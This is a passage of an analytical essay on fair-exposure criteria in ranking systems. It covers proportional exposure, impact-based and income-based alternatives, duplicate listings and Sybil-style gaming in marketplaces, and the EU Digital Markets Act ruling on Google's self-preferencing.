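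Researchers differ on how to measure exposure for a provider with several items. *TFROM* (2021), a recommendation method meant to be fair to both customers and providers, adds up the exposure of a provider's items. Li and colleagues divide that sum by the number of items, which makes the two musicians look equal even though one reaches ten times the audience. Singh and Joachims average both exposure and relevance within each group. The number of items then cancels out of the ratio, so their proportional rule still gives a group with ten times as many equally relevant items ten times the total exposure. Copied listings are an extreme case, and Di Nunzio and colleagues call them a blind spot in the reasoning behind fair ranking.

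Finally, the proof assumes that every item gets exactly its proportional share of attention, which is often impossible. Small errors can add up differently for different people. Suppose that five of ten articles each fall short of their due share by 1% of the total attention, and the other five each exceed theirs by the same amount. Unfairness is 0.10 on the measure that Biega and colleagues use, no matter who published the articles. If every publisher has equal numbers of both kinds, the errors cancel and no publisher loses anything. But if one publisher is due half of the attention and has all five articles that fell short, it gets 10% less than its fair share.

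### Harm in proportion to relevance

The algebra doesn't require weights to be positive. Suppose article A reports a twenty-year-old arrest, and its exposure harms the person arrested, with a weight of −1. That person's benefit is −0.85 and their merit is −0.6. The ratio is 1.42, the same as for the writers and the publisher, so the formula counts this person's share as fair too.

That would be unfair, because it would mean that the person deserves harm in proportion to how many searchers find the article useful, and more harm if curiosity about the case grows. Some people, such as a builder who cheats customers, may deserve bad publicity, but that depends on what they did, not on how many people want to read about it. The proof therefore covers, at most, the people whom exposure helps, not "everyone else" connected with an item.

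### A candidate's profile

The premises fit best when the item and the beneficiary are the same person, as with a candidate's profile on a job site. The candidate has a weight of 1 for that profile and 0 for all others, so there is nothing to add up. Exposure is usually good for them, unless their current boss sees the profile.

Two of the premises are still doubtful. Benefit is unlikely to be proportional to exposure, because a candidate can usually accept only one job. Relevance also depends on who is searching. Ekstrand and colleagues imagine a pianist on a job site used mainly to hire carpenters and electricians. The pianist has low relevance there because few employers want one, however well the pianist plays. Low exposure may still be sensible, because showing the profile more often wouldn't help the pianist much, but that doesn't mean the pianist deserves less than a carpenter.

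### A poem with no living author

Singh and Joachims suggest that library books may not need strong rights when someone searches for one. They contrast books with job candidates, but living authors may care a good deal about whether people find their books. The contrast is clearer when an item has no living provider.

Suppose a search for poems about the sea returns three poems with relevance 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Living poets wrote the two more relevant ones. The author of the third died in 1850 with no heirs, and the poem is on a volunteer-run website that earns no income. No provider gains from its exposure, so its attribution weight is 0 for every provider. Readers may enjoy the poem, but ranking quality already includes that benefit.

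Fairness to items gives the poems exposures of 0.85, 0.71 and 0.57, as with the three articles. If the system instead always put the old poem last and divided the top two places between the living poets in proportion to relevance, the exposures would be 0.89, 0.74 and 0.50. Both living poets would get about 4% more exposure, still in equal amounts per unit of merit, and ranking quality would rise by about 1%. In this case, treating the old poem fairly makes the living poets and the searchers slightly worse off and benefits no provider.

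## When more exposure is not more benefit

The old poem is unusual because no provider gains from its exposure. Most items have a provider who wants people to see them, but that provider's benefit may not rise with exposure. When a booking site lists a hotel third, some travellers may look at the listing, a few may book a room, and the owner may end up better off, but each step can happen without the next. Travellers may stop reading at the second hotel, or look at the third and book another. The owner may sell a room that a regular guest would have taken anyway, and then owe the site a commission.

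A ranking system directly controls only the placement. It uses an attention curve to estimate how many people look, and the exposure criteria stop there. Whatever exposure leads to, such as clicks, bookings or income, is its impact. In a simple model, the whole chain is:

Benefit = Exposure × Chance of being chosen once seen × Gain from being chosen

A fair share of exposure would be a fair share of benefit if every item gained equally from being seen. But items gain unequally even in Singh and Joachims's model, where the chance that someone who sees an item clicks on it equals its relevance. Suppose two items have relevance 0.8 and 0.4, and second place gets half as much attention as first. Sorting them by relevance makes exposure exactly proportional to relevance, at 1 and 0.5. The expected clicks are 0.8 and 0.2, so an item that is twice as relevant gets four times as many. In this model,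 exposure proportional to relevance always makes expected clicks proportional to the square of relevance. That may be acceptable if merit only entitles a provider to be seen, but it is harder to defend to a provider who needs to be chosen.

### Hotels in random order

Expedia ran an experiment in which some travellers saw hotels in random order. In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2016) analysed 166,036 searches from November 2012 to June 2013, just under a third of which showed hotels in random order. After adjustment for price, stars, reviews and other features, travellers clicked on a hotel in the top five places about 6 percentage points more often than on one below 20th place. The advantage was 2.7 points for sixth to tenth place and less than 1 point for 16th to 20th.

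About 6.7% of clicks in the shuffled lists led to a booking, and the hotel's position made no measurable difference to that rate. Hotels near the top still sold more rooms, because more people clicked on them. A press release about the published version, INFORMS's *Do we really buy those ‘Top-Rated’ deals when we shop online?* (2018), says that rankings don't necessarily affect purchase decisions directly, which is easy to misread as meaning that position doesn't affect sales.

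The result partly supports the exposure criteria. The extra clicks a hotel gained by moving up were as likely to become bookings as any others, so doubling a hotel's clicks should have about doubled its bookings. But the same number of clicks led to more bookings for some hotels than for others. Among hotels that travellers clicked on, a $100 higher price was associated with about one fewer booking per 100 clicks, and an extra point on the five-point review score was associated with 0.6 more. *Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue* reports that a poor position hurt higher-class hotels more, and that hotels with lower customer ratings were more likely to benefit from a place at the top.

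Under Expedia's usual ranking, hotels near the top also got more bookings per click, probably because Expedia put the hotels that best suited travellers there. Ursu estimated that the average effect of a position was equivalent to $2.64, while estimates from studies without random variation were as high as $35.

Expedia's data contain only searches with at least one click and over-represent searches that ended in a booking, so the pattern across positions is more reliable than the 6.7% figure. The data also include nothing after the sale. Booking sites typically took a commission of 10% to 25% from hotels, or $16 to $40 on a room at the average price of $160 a night, and nobody recorded whether the room would otherwise have stayed empty.

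### Timing

Patro and colleagues argue in *Fair ranking* that researchers should not equate exposure with benefit to the provider. One reason is that the value of a ranking position depends on when an item gets it. Job candidates need employers to see them before the vacancy is filled, and restaurants get more orders if an app recommends them to nearby customers at peak hours.

Their example for news has two agencies, A and B, that publish equally good articles on the same event at the same moment. The top place on a news site gets 0.6 units of attention and the second gets 0.4. The site puts A's article first, then makes up for it by putting B's first in the next period, so both agencies receive 1 unit of exposure. But by then many readers already know the story, and interest has fallen by half. Multiplying attention by interest gives:

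A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

B: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

A gets 14% more readers, though total exposure is equal. Patro and colleagues suggest weighting exposure by context, so that a place on the page counts for more while the news is fresh. Tossing a fair coin in each period to decide which article comes first would also help, because each agency could then expect 0.75. The problem is worst for amortized fairness, which relies on later exposure to make up for earlier losses.

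Early exposure can also affect how much exposure an item gets later. Clicks and sales raise a system's estimate of an item's relevance, and people are more likely to choose something that others have already chosen. Suppose two equally good songs come out on the same day, and listeners happen to see one of them first. That song's estimated relevance ends up at 0.6, and the other's at 0.4. Under a rule of proportional exposure, it would be fair for the first song to get 50% more exposure. Patro and colleagues warn that missing out on early exposure could threaten the survival of small providers. They think continuous rebalancing has not been proven to solve the problem.

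Attention can also spread from one item to another outside the ranking. In another of their examples, a shop recommends five products equally often, so each gets 20% of visits. Each product's page also links to two similar products, and a fifth of visitors follow one of these links. Each product therefore loses 4 percentage points and gains 2 for every page that links to it. Two products each have links from four pages and end up with 24%, while one has no links and ends up with 16%. The two most-linked products get 50% more visits than the unlinked one, even though the shop recommends them equally often.

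### Discrimination by the people who look

A ranking can also show people to searchers who won't consider them. Patro and colleagues imagine six workers on a job site, three in a red group and three in a blue group. Two employers each see a list of three workers, whose positions receive 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 units of attention. The first employer sees one red worker followed by two blue ones, and the second sees one blue worker followed by two red ones. Each group receives 1 unit of exposure in total, so the site has divided exposure equally.

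The second employer, however, is prejudiced against the blue group, so they skip the blue worker at the top and treat the two red workers as if they were first and second. The red group actually receives 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3, or 1.5 units of attention, and the blue group receives 0.3 + 0.1, or 0.4. The red workers get almost four times as much, even though the site's figures show the two groups as equal.

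Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju tested how much fair ranking helps when people make the final choice, using a large user study that simulated online hiring with data from TaskRabbit, a site where people hire freelancers for odd jobs. Fair rankings generally raised the rate at which participants selected candidates from under-represented groups, but how much they helped depended heavily on the job and the candidates' profiles. This suggests that the same increase in exposure can help candidates for one job a lot and candidates for another only a little. The participants weren't really hiring anyone, so the study can't show how large the effect would be on a working site. Patro and colleagues cite it as evidence that fair exposure may not improve outcomes evenly, or even substantially.

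### Exposure to the wrong searchers

Saito and Joachims, in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, show that proportional exposure can leave someone worse off than a random order would, even if nobody discriminates and the relevance scores are perfect. Their example has two searchers and two items. Suppose the searchers are employers and the items are the profiles of two candidates, Ruth and Omar. The relevance scores are:

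| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| First employer | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Second employer | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Each employer looks only at the top result, so there are 2 units of exposure to share. A candidate's impact is their exposure to each employer times their relevance to that employer, summed over all employers. This is the expected number of employers who see the candidate and find them relevant.

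Proportional exposure gives Ruth 1.3 units and Omar 0.7. The best arrangement for employers puts Ruth at the top for the first employer every time and for the second employer 30% of the time. Omar gets the other 70% of the second employer's searches, so his impact is 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28. If he had Ruth's places, his impact would be 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.42. He would also do better under a random order, which would give him half of each employer's attention and an impact of 0.35.

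Saito and Joachims propose two tests based on this comparison. A set of rankings is envy-free if no item would have more impact in the positions given to another item. It dominates random ranking if every item has at least as much impact as it would in a random order, and at least one has more. Proportional exposure fails both tests here because, as with the plumber and the electrician, it ignores whose attention each candidate gets.

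Their alternative is to choose the rankings that maximise the product of all the items' impacts, which economists call Nash social welfare. Sorting by relevance maximises the sum of impacts, which can be high even when one item gets nothing, but the product is zero if any item's impact is zero. In the example, the product is highest when Ruth always comes first for the first employer and Omar for the second.

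| Rule | Ruth's exposure | Omar's exposure | Ruth's impact | Omar's impact | Total impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | 2.0 | 0 | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Exposure proportional to relevance | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Random order | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Largest product of impacts | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

Total impact is also the value of the rankings to employers, so employers lose about 8% compared with sorting by relevance. Ruth and Omar both do better than they would under a random order, and neither would gain by swapping places.

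When only the top place gets attention, the product rule always passes both tests. With more places, Saito and Joachims prove that it comes close to passing them if every item has enough near-equivalents. They also simulated 100 searchers, 50 items and five visible places. When a few items were far more popular than the rest, sorting by relevance left 80% of items with at least 10% less impact than under a random order. The share was 40% with proportional exposure and zero with the product rule. However, the product rule was worse for searchers, and the difference grew as popularity became more unequal.

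### What the product rule leaves open

The product rule works well in the example because the two employers want different things. If all searchers had the same preferences, every item would have more impact in a position with more attention, so the only envy-free arrangement would give every item equal exposure. The product rule would lead to the same result, because an item's relevance would multiply its impact by a fixed amount, which doesn't change which arrangement has the largest product. Relevance would then not affect exposure, as with the rule about clicks when it is applied to single items.

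Saito and Joachims also offer an adjustable version, in which more relevant items count for more in the product:

Product of Impact(i) ^ (Merit(i) ^ α), over all items i

Merit is the item's total relevance to all searchers. Setting α to 0 gives the plain product, and higher values favour searchers. In the example, α = 1 gives Ruth an impact of 0.85 and Omar 0.36, and the result still passes both tests. With α = 2, the total rises to 1.24, slightly more than under proportional exposure, but Omar's impact falls to about 0.23, well below what a random order would give him. In the simulations, α = 1 reduced envy by more than 40% compared with proportional exposure, and searchers lost at most about 4%.

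Saito and Joachims developed their approach partly because they saw no good reason to make exposure proportional to merit rather than, say, its square. The adjustable version reintroduces that choice, because if all searchers have the same preferences, α = 1 makes exposure proportional to relevance where possible, and α = 2 makes it proportional to relevance squared.

Someone also has to decide what counts as impact. Saito and Joachims point out that a site could show men mainly for high-paying jobs and women mainly for low-paying ones and still satisfy fairness of exposure. The impact measure in their example would not capture this difference either, because it gives the same weight to every employer who finds a candidate relevant, whatever the job pays. Their framework allows a site to use revenue or another measure instead, so the measure could include pay, but only if the site has that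 information and chooses to use it.

### Sharing income

*Beyond Exposure* replaces exposure with income, a term that covers revenue, orders and other measurable gains. An item's income in each ranking is:

Income = Exposure × Income per unit of exposure at that time

The criterion requires an item's total income over many rankings to be proportional to its relevance. The paper's method, DIDRF, fills each list from the top, choosing the item with the best combination of relevance and shortfall in income. The "non-linear time-income functions" in the subtitle describe how the income from each unit of exposure changes over time. At any one moment, doubling an item's exposure still doubles its income. The model therefore suits news that loses value with age better than it suits a candidate who can accept only one job.

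The researchers tested DIDRF on standard collections of search results, combined with income patterns from the records of advertising campaigns and an online shop. In one test with known relevance scores, sorting by relevance gave an income unfairness of 24.18. DIDRF reduced this to 1.21 while keeping about 88% of the best possible ranking quality, and the next best method scored 1.34. These results show that DIDRF can use income data well. But the researchers gave the income data to all the fairness methods they compared, so the test doesn't show how unfair an ordinary exposure-based method would have been. They also matched documents to income patterns arbitrarily, so the results don't show how much income varies between real items of equal relevance.

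Equal income can also require very unequal exposure. Suppose two equally relevant articles earn 10 cents and 1 cent each time someone looks at them. To earn as much as the first, the second would need ten times as much exposure, or 91% of the total. Together they would then earn only a third of what they would with equal exposure. Readers might welcome this if the second article earns less because its publisher shows few advertisements. But if its publisher is bad at selling advertisements, it is hard to see why the other publisher should give up the exposure.

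### Sharing according to need

Besides letting providers value views and sales differently, Tu and colleagues give each provider a target, the gain that it expects. Fairness requires that

Gain / Expected gain is the same for every provider

They tested this on Amazon products, beers and businesses in Alaska, using random numbers for the values and targets because they had no real data on providers' needs. For musical instruments on Amazon, sorting by relevance produced an unfairness score of about 138,000. The best method designed for fair exposure reduced this to about 4,000, and the better of two versions of their own method, EquityRank, reduced it to 0.10.

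Most of the improvement came from using the targets at all. A simple method that always promotes the provider furthest behind its target scored 0.13 on the same data and did better than EquityRank on the beers. The exposure-based methods were also bound to do badly, because the targets were random and those methods had no information about them. EquityRank matched providers' preferences better than the simple method did. Under EquityRank, providers who valued sales more tended to get more of their gain from sales, while the simple method hardly showed this pattern.

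Setting the targets is the harder problem. Tu and colleagues say that the platform and the providers should ideally negotiate them, and suggest that merchants who pay higher promotional fees might expect greater returns. A fairness score based on such targets would partly measure whether those merchants got what they paid for. Tu and colleagues also suggest using the targets to protect disadvantaged providers, which is closer to the usual meaning of need, but the formula treats both kinds of target the same way.

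### A fair chance or a fair result

One reply to all these proposals is that exposure is what a ranking system can control. *Beyond Exposure* accepts this, and its method relies on another system to supply the income figures. Patro and colleagues also grant that exposure based on position is often a useful measure. Position-based exposure is an estimate too, but a site can improve it by shuffling some of its results, which need not disrupt many searches. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* reports that the most disruptive change, swapping the top two results, affected only about one in 11 of the randomised searches. It is much harder for a site to find out what a provider earns and whether the provider would have earned that money anyway.

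There is also a moral argument for stopping at exposure. A site may owe providers a fair chance to be chosen without owing them equal success, much as an employer may owe applicants a fair interview but not a job. Providers are responsible for some of what happens after people see them. In the Expedia data, a price $100 higher was associated with about one fewer booking per 100 clicks, compared with an average of 6.7. If a hotel raised its price by that much, the site would have to send it about 18% more clicks to keep its bookings the same, and other hotels would lose customers to make up for that hotel's decision.

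Someone who thinks sites owe providers only an opportunity still has reason to adjust exposure for when it happens and who is looking, rather than just count positions. A candidate whom employers see only after the job is filled did not have a fair chance at it, and the same is true of a news agency whose article ranked first only after half the readers had lost interest. Neither problem came from what the provider did after being seen. The case for adjusting exposure for prices or sales skills is much weaker.

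Discrimination is harder to classify, because it happens after exposure but isn't the provider's responsibility. In the example of the six workers, the site could make the results equal by showing only blue workers to the first employer and only red workers to the prejudiced one. Each group would then receive 1 unit of exposure and 1 unit of actual attention. The blue workers would gain nothing by swapping places with the red ones, since the prejudiced employer would ignore them. Yet the site would be hiding the blue workers from an employer because of the employer's prejudice, and this would not be unfair under either equal exposure or equal impact.

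## Sellers, listings and copies in marketplaces

Exposure criteria can go wrong even in a marketplace, because a seller can post the same listing twice. A marketplace seems like the easiest place to identify who benefits from exposure, since each listing names a seller, who earns money when someone buys.

### What a copy is worth

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each list an equally relevant phone charger, and shoppers look only at the top result. Proportional exposure puts each listing on top a third of the time. If Ana posts an identical copy of her listing, each of the four listings gets a quarter of the exposure. Ana's share rises to half, and Ben's and Chloe's fall to a quarter each, although Ana is selling nothing new.

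The copy may be less relevant than the original, for instance because it has no reviews yet. Let s be the seller's original share of total relevance, and let k be the copy's relevance divided by the original's. The seller's new share is:

New share = s × (1 + k) / (1 + s × k)

With s = 1/3 and k = 0.5, Ana gets 43% of the exposure, and Ben and Chloe get 29% each. Nine identical copies would give her 83%.

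Ben and Chloe can respond by posting copies of their own. If they do and Ana doesn't, her share falls to a fifth, and she can restore it to a third by copying too. In this example, copying raises a seller's share no matter what the others do. But if all three post one copy each, they each end up with a third again, and shoppers have to sort through six listings for three chargers.

The gain from copying a listing depends on how it affects relevance. Di Nunzio and colleagues point out that ratings and purchases contribute to relevance scores, so a seller who splits customers between two listings may lower the scores of both. If each of Ana's listings ended up with half the original's relevance, the two together would be due a third of the exposure, and she would gain nothing. Some other criteria are easier to exploit. If the rule about clicks were applied to single items, Ana could get half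 the exposure with a copy that hardly anyone wanted.

### The copying experiment

Sorting by relevance also rewards copying. Unless the system favours variety, an identical copy lands next to the original, and two places get more attention than one. Di Nunzio and colleagues tested whether fair ranking rewards copying more than sorting by relevance does. They simulated five items whose relevance fell in equal steps from 1 for the best to 0, 0.5 or 0.8 for the worst. They copied one item at a time, giving the copy either the same relevance as the original or half as much, and repeated the same search 100 times.

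One ranking method the researchers tested was greedy. For each search, it tried every possible order and chose the one with the best combination of ranking quality and fairness, given the attention each item had already received. The researchers could adjust the weight on fairness. They also tested Plackett-Luce sampling, which draws each list at random using the relevance scores.

Di Nunzio and colleagues report that copying brought more extra attention under the greedy method with equal weight on quality and fairness than under sorting by relevance, for every item, relevance gap and copying cost they tried. With a fairness weight of 0.2, the results were closer to those of sorting, though the most relevant items still gained a lot from copying. Copying brought about as much extra attention under Plackett-Luce sampling as under the greedy method with equal weights. Halving the copy's relevance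 made the gains smaller.

The relevance scores alone show how much a copy adds to what the best item's seller is due under exact proportionality:

| Relevance of the worst item | No copy | Copy with half the relevance | Identical copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 35% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 22% | 30% | 36% |

When items are close in relevance, as in the last row, an identical copy increases the seller's share by more than 60%. Under sorting, the same copy would add only 15% to the attention the best item gets, because most simulated searchers stop after a perfectly relevant result and never reach second place.

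That comparison depends on the attention curve. On the flatter curve from the job applicant example, where second place gets 63% as much attention as first, an identical copy would raise the best item's share under sorting from 34% to 49%. This 15-point gain is slightly larger than the 14-point gain under proportional exposure. Fair ranking therefore doesn't necessarily reward copying more than sorting does, at least for the best item.

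Di Nunzio and colleagues also tested the methods with just 20 searches, but only without copies. The greedy method did better than random sampling, which was less reliable with so few searches. A fairness weight of 0.1 was enough to remove most of the unfairness when the items were close in relevance, but it took about 0.3 when they were far apart.

The experiment used invented items, one search and one model of how people browse. Only one item had a copy at any time, and copying never lowered the original's relevance. The results show that a seller can gain from copying under fair ranking, but not how much they would gain on a real site.

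### Removing copies or counting sellers

A marketplace can ban copies and use software to find them, as Amazon does. But some near-copies are legitimate. A host might list the same flat once for short stays and once for monthly lets, or a shop might need separate listings for two versions of a cable. A strict filter would remove some of these, while a lenient one might miss a copy with a new photo and a reworded title.

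The alternative is to divide exposure among sellers instead of listings. Ana would then get a third in total, however many copies she posted. The marketplace would have to decide how much exposure a seller with several listings deserves. Adding up the relevance of the listings would reward copying again. Counting only the seller's best listing would remove that reward, but a shop with ten different chargers would then deserve no more than a shop with one.

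Averaging relevance across a seller's listings can penalise the seller for offering more choice. Suppose Ana and two other sellers each list one charger with relevance 0.8, and Ana then adds a different one with relevance 0.4. Her average falls to 0.6 and her share of exposure falls from 33% to 27%, even though some shoppers may prefer the new charger.

A better measure of a seller's merit might be the chance that a shopper finds at least one of the seller's listings useful. Suppose 40% of people searching for "controller" would find Ana's Xbox controller useful. Her merit is 0.4, and listing a copy doesn't change it. If she adds a PlayStation controller that would suit a different 40% of shoppers, her merit rises to 0.8. This measure distinguishes a copy from a useful addition without a separate test for duplicates. But the marketplace would have to estimate which shoppers each listing suits,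 which is much harder than estimating how many.

None of these measures stops Ana from opening a second account under another name. The system would then count four sellers, and she would again get half the exposure. *Fair ranking* calls this kind of manipulation a Sybil attack, in which one provider creates several copies of a profile or item. Checking tax numbers and bank accounts would make such attacks harder.

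A marketplace can also mistake separate sellers for one. If it decides that Ben and Chloe are the same person, it will give Ana half the exposure and Ben and Chloe a quarter each. All three would have received the same shares if Ana had posted a copy unnoticed. Even with accurate records, it is debatable whether two shops with the same owner but different staff and products should count as one seller.

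### Several people behind one listing

Some marketplaces, including Amazon, put several sellers of the same product on one page. This spares shoppers from seeing the product repeatedly, but it changes how much exposure each seller gets. Suppose three sellers offer an identical charger, and two others each offer a different one. If all five listings are equally relevant and have their own pages, each seller gets a fifth of the exposure. If the first three share a page, they split a third of the exposure and get a ninth each, while the other two sellers get a third each.

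The case against rewarding copies is weaker here because the matching listings benefit three different sellers. If exposure is a reward for offering a good product, the three sellers have earned one share between them. But if every seller is owed a chance to reach customers, combining their listings reduces each seller's chance by almost half.

The page's exposure may not benefit the three sellers equally either. If the main "buy" button leads to one seller's offer, that seller is likely to get most of the sales. The marketplace could give the page its exact share of exposure and still leave the other two with almost no customers. The manufacturer benefits whichever seller makes the sale.

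A holiday let may be listed under a property manager's account instead of its owner's. For example, a manager with four flats, each belonging to a different person, may compete with a host who has one equally relevant flat. Dividing exposure equally among listings gives each flat a fifth, so the manager's account gets 80%. Dividing it equally among accounts gives the manager and the host half each. Each of the four owners then gets an eighth, a quarter of what the host gets, only because they hired the same manager. If the manager takes a commission, both the manager and the flat's owner have a stake in every booking.

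The marketplace also gains from exposure, because it usually takes a cut of each sale. It may sell its own products too, as Amazon does. "Fair ranking" warns that such a platform has private data and controls the ranking, so it may be able to favour its own products in ways that other sellers can neither detect nor match.

### Reviews that hurt the seller

Shopping sites rank reviews as well as products. A review's provider is the customer who wrote it, but the seller often has more at stake. The seller benefits from more exposure for a favourable review but is harmed by more exposure for a critical one, so the seller's attribution weight for a critical review is negative.

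Suppose a product has four favourable reviews, which 78% of shoppers find useful, and one critical review, which 80% find useful. If the site sorts them by usefulness, the critical review always comes first. On the curve from the job applicants' example, it gets 34% of the attention, while proportional exposure would give it 20%. In this case, the fairness criterion protects the seller from a large loss caused by a two-point difference in usefulness, and shoppers see a mix of opinions closer to what customers wrote.

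Sellers can exploit this too. "Fair ranking" describes how providers recruit groups of users to post supportive reviews. If the seller adds five fake reviews that look as useful as the genuine favourable ones, the critical review's share falls from 20% to 10%. The copies now come from different accounts, and the seller who benefits isn't listed as the author of any of them. A rival who posts fake complaints is just as hard to identify from the reviews alone.

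Giving each review a fair share of exposure may be the wrong aim. If a critical review warns that a charger catches fire, shoppers need to see it first, and the seller has no good claim to have it shown less often. But on a page with several sellers, a complaint about one seller's late delivery could put shoppers off the others. Those other sellers have a much better reason to want the review moved, or at least labelled with the name of the seller it concerns.

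### Booking sites and the hotels they list

When someone searches the web for a hotel, the results may include the hotel's own website and several booking sites that list it. The hotel can gain from any of these links, but it keeps the full price only if the guest books directly. A booking site also shows rival hotels and earns a commission on whichever one the guest books.

More exposure for booking sites can still help hotels, especially small ones that travellers wouldn't otherwise find. It harms them when a booking site replaces a direct link that the guest would have used.

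The Hospitality Tribune's *HOTREC study finds Booking Holdings and Expedia Group capture 85%* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,713 hotels in 28 countries by HOTREC, a European hotel federation. Booking Holdings and Expedia Group accounted for more than 85% of bookings made through online travel agencies in Europe. The figure excludes direct bookings, and HOTREC wants stricter regulation of these companies. Common ownership also makes providers harder to count. Expedia Group owns both Expedia and Hotels.com, and Booking Holdings owns both Booking.com and Agoda, so a page that divides exposure among four booking sites could be dividing it between two companies.

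Hotels' own websites seem to get little attention in unpaid search results. Near Media's *Search Marketing Implications for European Hotel Suppliers* analysed Google hotel searches by 300 European consumers and found that Booking.com dominated the results. Most clicks went to advertisements, and hardly anyone engaged with hotels' websites in the unpaid results. Hardly anyone used Google's special box of comparison sites either, so giving a company a place on the page may not bring it many visitors.

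### The EU's rules on self-preferencing

The Digital Markets Act is an EU law that puts extra duties on the largest online platforms, called gatekeepers. Article 6(5) forbids a gatekeeper to rank its own services more favourably than similar services from other companies, and requires transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions for ranking. On July 23, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The rest of the €890 million was for restrictions in Google's app store. The Commission found that Google gave more prominence to its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results. The decision (European Commission, *Case DMA.100193*, 2026) also covers local places, translation and games.

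PPC Land's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026) explains the Commission's test. The test is met when Google shows a service of its own that goes beyond search, other companies have similar services in the results, and Google treats its own service better. A booking site counts as similar to Google's hotel service if it does similar tasks, even if travellers wouldn't substitute one for the other. Better treatment can mean a higher position, more frequent display, pictures, or tools for filtering offers.

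The Commission didn't have to prove that any company lost customers. It argued that reduced prominence may in itself count as a disadvantage to companies that would otherwise have been more visible. Like the exposure criteria, this treats visibility as worth protecting without measuring its impact. But Article 6(5) does not require exposure to be proportional to relevance. Google could give most of the attention to the best booking site and very little to one that is almost as good, as long as its own service competed on the same terms.

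The comparison with similar services mainly helps intermediaries, such as booking and price-comparison sites, because a hotel's own website sells rooms in one hotel and is not much like Google's service for comparing hotels. According to PPC Land, Google can comply either by giving similar services equal prominence or by no longer displaying its own prominently. Neither option guarantees more exposure for hotels' own sites. Removing Google's hotel features could even reduce their exposure, if those features were sending travellers directly to hotels.

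European Interest's *Commission sends preliminary findings to Alphabet under the Digital Markets Act* quotes an earlier Commission statement that mentions suppliers (businesses such as hotels and airlines that sell their own services) in connection with Google's favouring of its own products. But in July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to treat other companies' services fairly "by reference to its own services", which doesn't settle how Google should divide exposure between a booking site and a hotel.

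### Booking sites gain prominence

On September 8, 2026, Google changed its search results in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Search Engine Journal's *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA* (2026) describes two new boxes for searches about hotels, flights, long-distance trains and buses, and products. One is for aggregators, Google's term for services such as booking and comparison sites. It first shows the top-ranked aggregator's offers, and people can switch to another. The other is for suppliers and appears only if the aggregator box does.

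In *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results*, Foo reported for Reuters that hotels and airlines would appear below the booking sites, without real-time prices. But according to Google's documentation, the hotels' box can appear above or below the aggregators' box, depending on relevance and quality. ShortTermRentalz, a trade publication, adds that travellers can't filter the suppliers' box by date.

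Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests More DMA Changes In Europe Including Dropping Maps* (2024) describes a more even design that Google had proposed that year, with "equally formatted units" that would let people choose between comparison sites and suppliers. Google said then that free clicks for direct bookings had fallen by "as much as 30%" since its first changes under the law. By September 2026, Foo was reporting this as a 30% drop, without the "as much as". The figure comes from a company that opposes the rules, and it doesn't show how many travellers booked the same hotels by another route.

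Suppliers had already warned of this on the day of the fine. The *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), published by CER, a European railway association, welcomed the decision but cautioned that Google's solutions could structurally favour intermediaries over direct offers. It called for fair visibility for "all market participants, including direct suppliers". BEUC's *European Commission is right to prevent Google’s anti-steering and self-preferencing practices* (2026) supported the decision on behalf of consumer organisations.

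The loss is more definite for owners of holiday lets. Google removed its vacation-rental results from search in the European Economic Area, and a property-management company told hosts there that they would get no more views, clicks or bookings from that source. Their listings can still appear on Google Maps and Google's separate hotel site. PhocusWire, a travel-industry news site, reported that the head of HomeToGo, a booking site for holiday lets, called the change "a silver lining for fair competition". A booking site may well gain when Google stops competing with it, but a host who used to get guests from Google may now have to pay the booking site to reach them.

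Intermediaries can control access to advertising too. According to PPC Land, a shop can't bid directly for a place in Google's product advertisements in Europe. It has to list its products with a comparison-shopping service and pay that service, which decides which of the shop's offers to bid on. Even if Google treats every comparison service equally, a shop's exposure depends on which one it uses.

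In July, the Commission described the changes Google was testing as "substantial progress towards compliance". As of Search Engine Journal's report on September 9, it hadn't said whether the final design complied. If it does, a booking site will have a legal claim to compete with Google's own services on equal terms, but the hotels it lists will still depend on how the booking site ranks them. Another EU law, the Platform-to-Business Regulation, requires booking sites to tell hotels the main factors that determine their ranking, but not to give them a fair share of exposure. The Hospitality Tribune reports that the Commission is considering a proposal that could weaken that law.

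## Writers and publishers of documents

The writer and publisher of a document may want different things from the same reader, whereas a hotel and the booking site that lists it both want a booking. When someone finds a news article through a search, the publisher can show them advertisements or try to sell them a subscription, while the journalist gains a reader and perhaps some reputation. The article has only one place in the ranking, and fairness criteria that count articles don't distinguish between the publisher and the journalist.

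### What each of them gains

A news outlet's income from an article usually depends on how many people visit the page, but a staff journalist's salary doesn't, at least in the short run. If a search engine moves the article from tenth place to first, the outlet may earn more right away, while the journalist has to wait for a promotion or a better job offer, which may never come. But journalists keep their reputation when they change employers, and the outlet's old article then promotes someone who works for a competitor.

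Paywalls further divide the interests of writers and publishers. Suppose 1,000 people click on an article that only subscribers can read, and ten of them subscribe. The publisher may be delighted, but the writer has lost 990 readers. The writer would benefit more from a free copy on another site, which would be worse for the publisher.

Researchers rarely earn anything from sales of their papers and mostly want colleagues to read and cite them. The journal also wants citations, which raise its standing, but it may need subscriptions or visits to its site as well. Many papers exist in two versions, one on the journal's site and a free one posted by the authors. If a search engine ranks the free version first, the authors lose nothing and the journal loses a visit, though it still benefits if the reader later cites the published version. A duplicate filter might remove either version, and the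 authors would have much less reason than the journal to care which.

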